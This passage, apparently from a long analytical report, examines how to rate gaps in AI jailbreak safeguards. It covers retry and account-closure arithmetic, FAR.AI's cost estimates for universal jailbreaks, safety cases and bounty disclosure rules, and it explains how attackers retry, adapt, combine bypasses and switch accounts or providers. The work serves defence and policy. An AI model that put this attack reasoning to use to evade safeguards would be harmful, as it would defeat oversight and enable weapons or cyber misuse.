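Repeating the same request sometimes works too, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that sent each request several times without changes. Every request appeared to succeed eventually when answers were only checked for typical refusal phrases. The success rate was 50% when another model graded the answers and 42% in an informal manual review. Grading errors matter more as the number of tries grows. If a grader mistakes 2% of failures for successes, it has a 60% chance of reporting at least one success in 45 failed tries.

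Attackers can also do better than they would with independent tries, because they learn from failures. If an attacker starts with a 5% chance of success and gains five percentage points after every block, their chance of having succeeded at least once passes 90% on the ninth try. If the chance stayed at 5%, that would take 45 tries.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with single requests and with attacks that continue over several turns. The longer attacks raised the success rate from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. An attacker would need about ten independent single requests to match the GPT-5.4 result. But three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single requests, so continuing a conversation doesn't always help the attacker.

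Skill also varies a lot between attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million messages sent in competitions broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, although the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent that many would almost certainly succeed. So either most participants gave up after a handful of messages, or a minority were far better than the rest. A developer that puts the average rate into the formula could overestimate a novice's chance of success and underestimate an expert's.

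### Making a blocked attempt expensive

Closing accounts is the most direct way to limit retries. If each try succeeds with probability *m*, and each block leads the developer to close the account with probability *q*, then:

Chance of success before closure = *m* ÷ (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *q*)

| Chance that a block closes the account | Success at 60% coverage | Success at 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
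| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 87% | 34% |
| 50% | 57% | 10% |
| 100% | 40% | 5% |

Closing an attacker's account adds little protection at 60% coverage, because the attacker usually succeeds first. It adds a lot at 95% coverage, where an attacker who lost an account with every block would need 20 accounts on average to succeed.

The developer can't be that strict, because classifiers also block innocent people. If classifiers were triggered in 5% of sessions, the upper limit Anthropic gave for Fable 5, and every trigger closed the account, a customer with two sessions a day would have a 95% chance of losing the account within a month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool and lists milder steps, such as extra monitoring or stricter blocking for the account. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can also label traffic by end user, so that OpenAI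 can act against one person without cutting off the business.

An attacker can easily open twenty accounts if each one requires only a new email address. Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get, but developers often require them only for access with looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two such tiers for approved defenders, one with general models and one with models trained for cybersecurity. These checks make the looser settings harder for an attacker to reach, but they don't stop a banned user from opening another ordinary account.

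Rate limits matter most when review is slow. The hypothetical monitor takes up to a day to review a request, and during that time the attacker can try as often as the rate limit allows. With ten tries, the chance of at least one success is 40% at 95% coverage and over 99% at 60% coverage. Few customers would accept a limit of ten requests a day. A limit on blocked requests would be more practical, since most customers would rarely reach it.

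Developers can also make failed attacks less informative. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reported that attacks aimed at each safeguard in turn succeeded where ordinary attacks failed. The paper advises developers not to reveal which safeguard blocked a request, including through differences in response time or format. But honest users benefit from knowing why a request failed. Fable 5, for instance, notifies users when a weaker model has taken over, which also tells an attacker that a classifier intervened.

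### Before the answer or after it

A safeguard that acts before the user receives an answer reduces the chance of success on each try. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, has classifiers that monitor its internal activations as it writes. If they detect a possible problem, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's real-time monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. If those rates applied to independent jailbreak attempts, an attacker would have a 15% chance of getting past the monitoring within three tries in biology and a 48% chance in cybersecurity.

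Safeguards that act later can still prevent harm if the attacker needs more help. Suppose an attack takes ten days and the monitor has a 50% chance each day of getting the account closed. The attacker finishes on the same account about once in 1,000 attempts. If the daily chance is 10%, they finish 35% of the time. Both figures assume that the daily chances are independent, but a monitor that can't detect this kind of request will probably miss it on all ten days.

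Even after an account is closed, the attacker can continue from another account or with another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race between an attacker trying several models and the security staff who might notice. Blocks at one company don't count towards account closure at another unless the companies share information.

Late detection can help even after a single dangerous answer, if someone can act before the attacker does. If a developer finds that its model has revealed an unknown software flaw, it could warn the software's maintainers, who might fix the flaw in time. An attacker building a biological weapon would still have weeks or months of laboratory work to do, so a report to the police could help prevent the attack. But an attacker with a ready-made exploit may do damage within minutes.

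### One answer or a long campaign

OpenAI expects a biological attacker to need repeated help, so it is less concerned about single harmful answers. Anthropic's biology bounties focus on universal jailbreaks for much the same reason. For cybersecurity, OpenAI expects serious attacks to take dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the resources an attacker needs would grow exponentially.

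The number of tries an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of steps only if being blocked erases their earlier progress. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers and each try succeeds 40% of the time. If they can retry each step separately and keep the answers they have, they need 25 tries on average. If any block sends them back to the beginning, they need about 16,000. A safeguard that blocks requests but has no lasting effect on the attacker lets them retry each step. Closing their account can force them to start over, but only if they can't resume the work elsewhere.

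A reliable jailbreak undermines the argument in a different way. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures reliability by counting an attack as successful only if all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of success, five in a row succeed 1% of the time. If the chance instead varies between jailbreaks, following the same beta distribution as before, five in a row succeed 17% of the time. This variation makes retrying a particular request less useful, but it makes long campaigns more feasible because some jailbreaks work almost every time.

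OpenAI found a jailbreak of this kind in its own testing. It used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it still solved 10.0%. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being blocked, and one block ended the task, only about one task in 29,000 would have survived 200 calls, so the jailbreak must have got some whole tasks past the safeguards. After OpenAI added mitigations, the jailbreak's success rate fell to 0%.

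An attacker running a campaign therefore gains much less from the hypothetical gap if the output classifier's misses are scattered than if they follow a pattern the attacker can learn. The difference hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one answer.

### The price of breaking current models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) explains how FAR.AI arrived at its prices for jailbreaking four leading models. The team assembled 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. It used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To save money, the team first tried each combination on a few requests, then ran only the promising combinations on the full set. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked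 on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, chosen by tester | Average cost of each, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by random search, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. The same lower bound applies to biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search also found none. The cost of breaking a model can evidently vary widely between domains, so a single figure for the whole model can mislead.

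The prices depend heavily on how the attacker works. Skipping the quick first screen and testing every combination in full would make a jailbreak roughly five to eleven times as expensive in the domains where the team found one. The tester's choices raised the share of Grok combinations that worked from 6% to 77%. The estimates cover only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time or the cost of replacing closed accounts, and they assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

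FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discoverable combination of these attacks should reliably get a model to give practical help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use. Failing it is strong evidence against relying on a product's remaining safeguards in that domain, because an attacker can get past all of them for a few hundred dollars. Passing is much weaker evidence in their favour, and FAR.AI says passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

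### What a failed search shows

None of the 1,000 random combinations worked, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at over 100 million, so roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist. The search does show that they are rare, which makes them harder to find at random.

The threshold also leaves out jailbreaks that matter. With one try per request, the hypothetical gap would yield answers to about 40% of requests, below the 75% needed to count as universal. With three independent tries, it would reach 78% and qualify. The automatic graders also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample.

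Most importantly, FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, but cost much more to run. The search therefore provides little evidence about what a well-funded attacker who learns from each failure could do.

OpenAI reports that other testers, at the UK AI Security Institute, found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before its July release, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as developing exploits. The institute's testers had help that attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live results from its classifiers, so an outsider would probably have needed longer. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

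In August, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They gave no details, and they may have meant one of the institute's findings. This doesn't contradict the leaderboard, which Gleave co-authored, because FAR.AI searched one set of fixed attacks after OpenAI had worked on the institute's findings, whereas the August article concerned jailbreaks found by any method. The institute's Xander Davies described a similar pattern for earlier models in *State of Jailbreaks*, reporting that his team had broken every frontier model it tested, although this took much more effort than it used to.

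Newer models still fail occasionally. In Gray Swan's November tests, a single attempt broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The rates for Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 164 of them for a 90% chance of breaking Astra's chemical weapons safeguards at least once, and 40 for Neon's. Gray Swan's attacks differ from FAR.AI's, so these rates can't be used to judge whether the newer models are better protected than the ones in the July tests.

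Outside testers also have less time to search than they used to. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes an evaluator who said the time for testing a model before release had shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days. At the same pace, testers would make about a seventh as many attempts in five days, so if none succeeded, the lowest success rate they could rule out would be about seven times as high. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

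## When partial coverage justifies a low rating

A developer that gives a covered gap a low rating is relying on its other safeguards and should be able to explain why that is reasonable. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation present such explanations in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

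Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply the format to a hypothetical AI assistant with refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks and account bans. Their argument is about the risk from the whole assistant, but several of its claims also make sense for a single gap. The six premises below adapt those claims and draw on the rating methods already described. They are a proposal, not an official test. Another safeguard justifies a low rating for a gap if:

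1. It checks the same traffic in every product and access route.
2. It stops most requests that use this gap, and not merely most harmful requests.
3. It continues to do so against someone who retries and adapts.
4. It acts before the harm is done.
5. It will stay in place while the gap is open.
6. What still gets through can do only limited harm.

### Whether the coverage exists

Developers offer the same model through chat apps, APIs and special programmes for approved customers, and the safeguards can differ between them. Anthropic's contractors, for example, used its models for almost a year on platforms where a setting had switched off the classifiers. Average coverage can be high even when one route is unprotected. Suppose a second classifier, which checks outputs, stops 95% of the requests that the first one misses but runs on only 95% of traffic. Average coverage is about 90%, but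 the second classifier can't stop an attacker who finds the route where it doesn't run.

To rule this out, the developer can send the same requests through every route and record which safeguard blocks each one. Clymer and colleagues similarly require the safeguards in a test to be a conservative stand-in for those in the product. In their example, the developer retrains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours and, during the test, also after every three successful requests. Experts judge the test still fair because a real attacker couldn't use more than three answers a day. If one route lacks the second safeguard, the developer can rate the gap separately for that route and publish the higher rating.

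The requirement to measure coverage on the gap itself has a parallel in accounting. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal checks on its accounts, an auditor who finds a weak check must consider whether another one compensates for it. The second check counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. By the same reasoning, a classifier's good record on other harmful requests shouldn't count toward its coverage of this gap.

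But stopping most of the requests in a gap doesn't always justify a low rating. The invented output classifier stops 60% of them, which barely hinders an attacker. The coverage needed for a low rating depends on how severe the gap would be by itself. If each severity level is *k* times as serious as the one below, bringing a gap that would be Critical down three levels to Low requires a conditional miss rate of at most 1 ÷ *k*³, even if harm is only proportional to the number of requests that get through.

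| Ratio between levels (*k*) | Highest acceptable miss rate inside the gap | Test requests needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7% | 80 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last column shows the number of randomly sampled requests from the gap that the other safeguard would have to stop, with no misses, to show this with 95% confidence. The invented test contains only 50 requests.

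### Whether it holds against an attacker

Such tests use requests written beforehand, whereas an attacker can revise a request each time it is blocked. The attacker doesn't have to do this by hand. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Skilled testers who try to evade the safeguards provide better evidence. Clymer and colleagues record how long each tester spends trying and how many harmful requests succeed in that time. The testers may send any input, start with the easiest requests and buy jailbreaks on the black market. They earn more if they succeed, and none of them owns shares in the developer. The developer doesn't train its safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through the routine updates that real attackers would also face. Otherwise the safeguards could become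 good at stopping only these testers.

To adapt this method to a single gap, a developer could give the testers a working bypass of the input classifier and measure how long they take to get past the other safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues then convert the extra time into risk. If an attacker could use *Q* answers a day from a model without safeguards, and getting *r* answers past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) days of extra work, then:

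Time needed for *r* answers = *r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)

Suppose an attack takes 20 answers, the attacker can use one a day, and the safeguards add two days of work per answer. The attack then takes 60 days instead of 20. If 40% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 60, the safeguards prevent three-quarters of the attacks. These numbers are invented, and Clymer and colleagues warn that real estimates would be highly uncertain. Still, delay is a good measure of partial coverage, which mostly slows down attackers who can retry.

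Safeguards that detect misuse afterwards also have to be fast enough. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer a month to respond to new threats. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless, but the risk took three months to pass the acceptable threshold, so a month was fast enough. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. A developer that relies on late detection therefore has to know how long the attack takes as well as how quickly its reviewers work.

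The developer also has to keep the safeguard running. Clymer and colleagues argue that it will, citing the developer's own procedures and judging that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That overlooks the company's own reasons for changing them. Anthropic, for example, adjusted its biology classifier after launch to block fewer harmless requests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly criticises safety cases for AI alignment because, unlike those in older industries, they rarely consider how to manage hazards over a system's whole life.

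A developer could provide stronger evidence by listing the ratings that depend on each safeguard and forbidding anyone to weaken that safeguard until an assessor has redone those ratings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* classifies such measures as "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective over time.

### Whether the remaining harm is limited

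Limiting how many answers get through doesn't necessarily limit the harm. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is difficult to justify when a small number of requests can do significant harm. Jailbreaks sometimes make answers worse, so experts can compare the answers that got past the safeguards with those of an unprotected model. But a later attacker may get a better answer than any the experts reviewed.

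The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance for developers, suggests adding a margin of safety to estimates of the remaining risk, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. A developer that has measured 98% coverage might therefore assume only 90% if the harm would be severe or the test was small.

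### Which premises can make up for each other

Some of these premises concern quantities, and a good value for one can compensate for a bad value for another:

Expected harm = number of attempts × conditional miss rate × harm per answer

If a classifier misses 10% of requests that would each do $1,000 of damage if answered, the expected damage is $100 per attempt. The expected damage is the same if a classifier misses 0.01% of requests that would each do $1 million of damage. The two gaps could reasonably get the same rating, even though the first classifier is far less reliable. Similarly, a slow safeguard can be good enough if the attack is even slower.

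The premises about traffic and permanence are different because a classifier covers nothing when it isn't running. Stopping 99.9% of requests in the chat app doesn't protect the programming interface, and last month's coverage doesn't protect anyone after the developer switches the classifier off. A high score on prepared requests also can't replace evidence about attackers who adapt, since adapting may change the score.

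If the answers would do little damage even without a second safeguard, the gap deserves a low rating almost regardless of other factors. In that case, the limited harm justifies the rating, not the partial coverage.

With the hypothetical gap, a few tries usually produce an answer, and a single answer is seriously harmful. The gap therefore doesn't deserve a low rating, even if the output classifier runs everywhere and never changes.

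### The invented gap under each method

The table below collects the earlier sections' ratings of the invented gap and adds a version in which the output classifier stops 49 of the 50 requests. The calculations for that version are new, except where an earlier section covered it.

| Method | No output classifier | 60% coverage (the invented system) | 98% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS, if the answer counts as disclosed information | 8.7, High | 8.2, High | 8.2, High |
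| CWSS, using the conditional miss rate as the weight | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| CJS, if the technique is public | At or near Critical | At or near Critical | Lower for ease and probably breadth |
| Five-question bounty, chance of the top reward | 100% | About 1% | About 3 in a billion |
| Windows criteria, with the classifiers as one boundary | Security update | Security update | Security update |
| INES, if the worst case is a major accident | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
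| LOPA, harmful answers per 1,000 requests | 50 | 50 (no credit) | 1 |
| NRC colours, with a 1 in 100 million chance of disaster per answer | White | White | Green |

At 60% coverage, six of the eight methods rate the gap about the same as they would without the output classifier. The exceptions are CWSS, which multiplies the score by the miss rate, and the bounty, in which the researcher needs five answers.

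The methods disagree much more at 98% coverage. LOPA and the NRC's colours depend on how often attacks succeed, so cutting successes by 98% changes their ratings a lot. The Windows criteria depend on whether anything gets past the boundary, and one request still does. INES and CVSS are too coarse to reflect the improvement from 60% to 98%.

CJS and the bounty differ because CJS rates a single successful jailbreak, while the bounty assumes an attacker who needs several answers.

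Most of these methods therefore offer little support for a low rating when a developer cites 60% coverage. A developer with 98% coverage could find a method to support almost any rating, so it should have to say how many answers it assumes an attacker needs, and whether the rating describes what is possible or how often it happens.

### Five harder cases

Suppose the developer rates a gap in the input classifier low because the output classifier stops 98% of the requests that get through it, but a researcher has reported a bypass of the output classifier that nobody has fixed. The developer rates that bypass low too, because the input classifier stops most requests that use it. Each low rating relies on a safeguard with a known weakness. If one request can use both weaknesses, the 98% figure doesn't apply to attackers who know both techniques. The figure may still hold if the techniques interfere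 with each other. The developer can find out by testing them together on the complete system. Until then, the developer shouldn't use either safeguard to justify a low rating for a gap in the other.

Suppose the developer tries this and the two low-rated gaps combine into a complete bypass. Under the PCAOB standard, individually minor weaknesses can together amount to a material weakness, the most serious grade. Auditors have to check for this among weaknesses that affect the same account. A developer could check whether open gaps that involve the same kind of harm combine into a bypass. If each classifier had 20 gaps, there would be 400 pairs, few enough for an automated test.

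The developer should give the combination of the two gaps its own entry, rated as a complete bypass. Raising both original ratings would exaggerate the problem, since closing either gap stops the bypass. But without a separate entry, each team could leave the repair to the other.

The third case is a gap covered only by offline monitoring. The PCAOB's older *Auditing Standard No. 2* has a similar example about transactions between companies in the same group. The company's checks on individual transactions were deficient, but its monthly checks should have caught any material error. The auditor should therefore call the problem a significant deficiency, one grade below a material weakness. The monthly checks didn't count as covering smaller errors, because the company hadn't designed them to catch those.

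Late detection works in accounting because a company can correct an error before it publishes its financial statements, but a developer can't take back a dangerous answer. Monitoring can therefore justify a lower rating only for long attacks, and only if tests show that reviewers usually close the attacker's account in time to stop the attack and that the attacker can't easily continue elsewhere. If the same gap also allows an attack that needs only one answer, the developer should publish the higher rating.

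In the fourth case, the developer has trained both classifiers on the same data. That is a reason to suspect they share blind spots, but not proof, since Anthropic's probe and its larger external classifier had similar training data and still complemented each other well. The test may be a bigger problem. If the developer takes its test requests from the same collection, both classifiers will probably do well on them, and the test won't include the kinds of request that nobody thought to collect.

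The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends avoiding overlap between a model's training data and the data used to evaluate its capabilities, and measuring any overlap that remains. The same precaution makes sense for classifiers. If an output classifier misses 2% of the cases in the gap when tested on the developer's own requests but 30% when tested on new requests from outsiders, the developer should use the 30% figure to decide how much the classifier lowers the gap's severity rating.

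In the last and hardest case, coverage is 99%, but a request that gets through could contribute to a catastrophe. On a scale where each level is five times as serious as the one below, a hundredfold reduction in harm lowers the rating by 2.9 levels, almost enough to turn Critical into Low. But Critical has no upper limit, so subtracting levels from it can badly understate the remaining harm. Suppose Critical starts at 100 expected deaths and a successful request would cause a million. After a hundredfold reduction, the expected toll is 10,000, still a hundred times the threshold. An assessor should therefore apply the credit to the estimated harm before converting it into a level.

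Even that is too generous if the attacker can retry, since 230 independent tries give a 90% chance of at least one success. The gap should stay Critical.

One objection is that nearly every gap in a biology safeguard would then be Critical, so engineers could no longer use the ratings to decide which to fix first. Clymer and colleagues similarly worry about evaluations so conservative that they "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. However, engineers can still use coverage to set the order of repairs. They should fix a Critical gap with no coverage before one with 99% coverage, and they can do so without calling the second one minor.

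### Three remedies

#### A floor

One remedy is to set a minimum severity rating that credit for other safeguards can't lower, as Anthropic's draft scale does. This guards against optimistic claims about untested safeguards, but the rating may not change even when a developer greatly improves its second safeguard.

A narrower floor that applies only to gaps where a few answers could do catastrophic harm seems better than a general one, because it withholds credit only where partial coverage is least useful. Developers would then argue about which gaps qualify, but the dispute would at least be about the harm, which outside experts can help assess without access to the safeguards.

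#### Two published numbers

Another remedy is to publish one rating for the gap alone and another for the system as it stands. Both can come from the approach in U.S. AI Safety Institute guidance, which suggests testing a model with and without safeguards and assessing the "residual risk" once they are in place. For a single gap, the developer would switch only the covering safeguard on and off and keep the rest of the system the same.

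The difference between the two ratings shows how much depends on the other safeguard. If a gap is rated Critical alone and Low in the complete system, everyone can see that it would become Critical if the developer removed the other safeguard. During the Fable 5 dispute, two ratings could have separated the argument that the output was harmless, which affects both ratings, from the argument that other layers would stop it, which affects only the rating for the complete system.

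People may still quote whichever rating suits them. CVSS has separate labels for scores that include local protections, but Tenable, a security company, didn't expect the labels to greatly reduce how often people casually say just "CVSS". Attackers could also infer from a large difference between the two ratings that a single safeguard provides most of the protection. The developer could publish both ratings but give the details only to governments and trusted testers. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that developers needn't share commercially sensitive details of their safeguards with everyone involved.

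#### Credit only for measured coverage

The remaining remedy is to lower a gap's severity rating only for coverage that the developer has measured on that gap. In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly tells developers to gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. Under CWSS, by contrast, developers can benefit from leaving a control untested.

The UK AI Security Institute's principles allow evidence from testing safeguards together or individually. A combined test shows what gets through the whole system, but not how much each safeguard contributes. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises Clymer and colleagues' safety case, explains that testing everything at once is often impractical, so developers can test components separately and combine the results.

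Measuring a safeguard's effect separately works well for account bans. Constant bans would interrupt the testers, so in Clymer and colleagues' main test, they keep their accounts and learn when they would have been banned. The developer then adds the time needed to replace an account, which a separate team measures. The calculation is reasonable if replacing an account takes about the same time whatever the attacker was asking for.

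The same approach fails when two classifiers tend to miss the same requests, so the developer has to run the second classifier on the requests the first one missed.

The credit should also reflect how much testing the developer has done, so it should be based on the 95% upper confidence limit for the miss rate. If the output classifier stops 49 of 50 requests, its measured miss rate is 2%, which would give 2.4 levels of credit on the fivefold scale. But the upper limit is about 9%, which gives only 1.5 levels. If the classifier misses 10 of 500 requests, the measured rate is still 2%, but the upper limit falls to about 3.4% and the credit rises to 2.1 levels.

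Tests of how well other safeguards cover a gap are still weak evidence of how well those safeguards would stop an attacker who adapts. The tests also take time, and a developer may have to publish a rating before they are finished. It can then rate the gap without credit for the other safeguards. That rating may be too high, but the developer can lower it if the finished tests justify a lower one.

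Measured credit seems the most important of the three remedies because it directly addresses shared training data and untested combinations. Publishing two ratings also depends on it, since the second rating would mislead readers if it relied on a guess. A floor is still necessary when a single answer could be catastrophic, because no realistic number of test requests can show that an attacker will never get that answer.

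If a developer adopted all three, its entry for the invented gap might be "Critical alone, Critical with present safeguards, 30 of 50 test requests stopped". An official could see from this that the second classifier exists but isn't enough.

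## Who assigns the rating and when it should be revised

Usually only the developer can tell how many requests a second classifier stopped, so crediting other safeguards in the severity rating means relying on information from the company that sells the product.

An outsider who sends the invented system random requests from the reported family gets answers to about 40% of them. That would happen if the input classifier missed the whole family and the output classifier stopped 60% of it, but also if the input classifier stopped 60% and the output classifier stopped nothing. So outsiders can check a rating for the system as it stands, much as FAR.AI did for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but they can't check the rating for one gap alone.

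This leaves the developer a lot of discretion. On a scale where each level is five times as serious as the one below, the output classifier's conditional miss rate of 40% supports a credit of 0.6 levels, while its overall miss rate of 5% would seem to support 1.9. A developer that used the wrong figure, accidentally or deliberately, could publish a rating more than a level too low, and nobody who saw only the rating could detect the error.

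It may be unclear who inside the company makes the decision. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority".

### Complaints about self-grading

In their August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, of the AI safety non-profit MATS Research, argue that developers have reasons to rate findings too low. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. A written record of a danger could also help someone suing the company prove negligence, so the company may prefer not to acknowledge a report at all.

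The evidence for the second motive is weak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Fear of lawsuits could explain the lack of a further response, but so could having too few staff to handle the emails.

Their complaint about rubrics is easier to verify. OpenAI and Anthropic grade submissions to their biology bounties against criteria that researchers can't see. Standards also differ between companies, so one developer might give little weight to a finding that another rates as top severity. Researchers who disagree with a rating have no independent expert to appeal to. This is especially a problem when other safeguards cover the gap, because a researcher who is told that another layer would have stopped the attack has no data to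 dispute it.

Both bounties also require non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. If either company gives a finding a low rating because another safeguard covers it, the researcher can't ask an outside expert whether the rating was reasonable, or warn anyone if that safeguard later disappears. It is also unclear whether the researcher may tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

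Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks has much looser terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension rather than to a difference in how dangerous the two subjects are.

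They want developers to limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers. Developers should also publish a rubric detailed enough for a biologist or security expert to apply, and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could still overrule the expert, but only if its leadership approved and the case was counted in published statistics, which would expose a habit of rating too low.

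Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for the longer term. It would accept reports all year, grade them against one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Researchers would have to stay silent only for a limited time while developers fixed the problem. The clearinghouse would then help the researchers publish, pay them from a fund that developers financed, and release statistics on how severe jailbreaks were and how long the fixes took. The proposal is modeled on CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though developers don't have to respond to them.

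### What developers can reasonably keep secret

Some of this secrecy protects the public, since details of the coverage would also help attackers. CNAS reports that the strongest recent jailbreaking method improves its attacks using only a product's responses. Attackers who also knew how the safeguards fit together would presumably do better. A detailed public rubric for biological weapons might show which answers experts consider most useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could cause serious harm.

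These reasons justify keeping details from the public, but not from a trusted assessor. A clearinghouse would need some of those details, because its specialists could judge how dangerous an answer was but couldn't measure coverage without seeing each classifier's decisions. It could write several hundred new requests modeled on those that exploit the gap, then have the developer run them with every classifier switched on and logging, and return only the counts. If the clearinghouse kept the requests secret until the test, the developer couldn't train on them first.

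Developers have previously granted more access than this. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the institute live results from the classifiers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

Who runs the clearinghouse matters as much as what information it can access. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Such a body could usefully write a common rubric, but if it also graded findings, the companies would still be judging their own products as a group.

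### What depends on the rating

Under Anthropic's draft scale, gaps rated more severe get a faster response, and bounties usually pay more for worse findings. Rating a gap low because other safeguards partly cover it can therefore delay the repair, cost the researcher money, and affect people outside the company.

#### Other developers

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists jailbreaks as an example. A developer shouldn't decide whether a gap is worth sharing based on how well its own other safeguards cover it. Suppose the same family of requests gets past the input classifiers of two companies, but only one has an output classifier that stops it. That company could rate the gap Low for its own product, but this rating would mislead the other company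 if it relied on it. Companies should share a rating of the gap alone, without counting other safeguards, much as software vendors publish a CVSS Base score and leave customers to adjust it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) explains that recipients may use shared information only for safety and security, such as strengthening their defences or looking for the same weakness in their own systems. The participants then were the Forum's six member companies. SpaceXAI was not among them, although its Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak of the four models FAR.AI tested.

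#### Reporting to the authorities

The same brief distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a defined event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum wants near misses to be shared voluntarily, and a covered gap is a near miss in this sense. The Forum argues that broad reporting duties would bury the serious reports, and that companies would share less with each other if sharing could trigger a duty to report. The argument is plausible, but it comes from the companies that would have to report. Voluntary reporting has also worked badly in the chemical industry, where companies record far fewer near misses than specialists think they should.

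California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The law defines four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without authorisation, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
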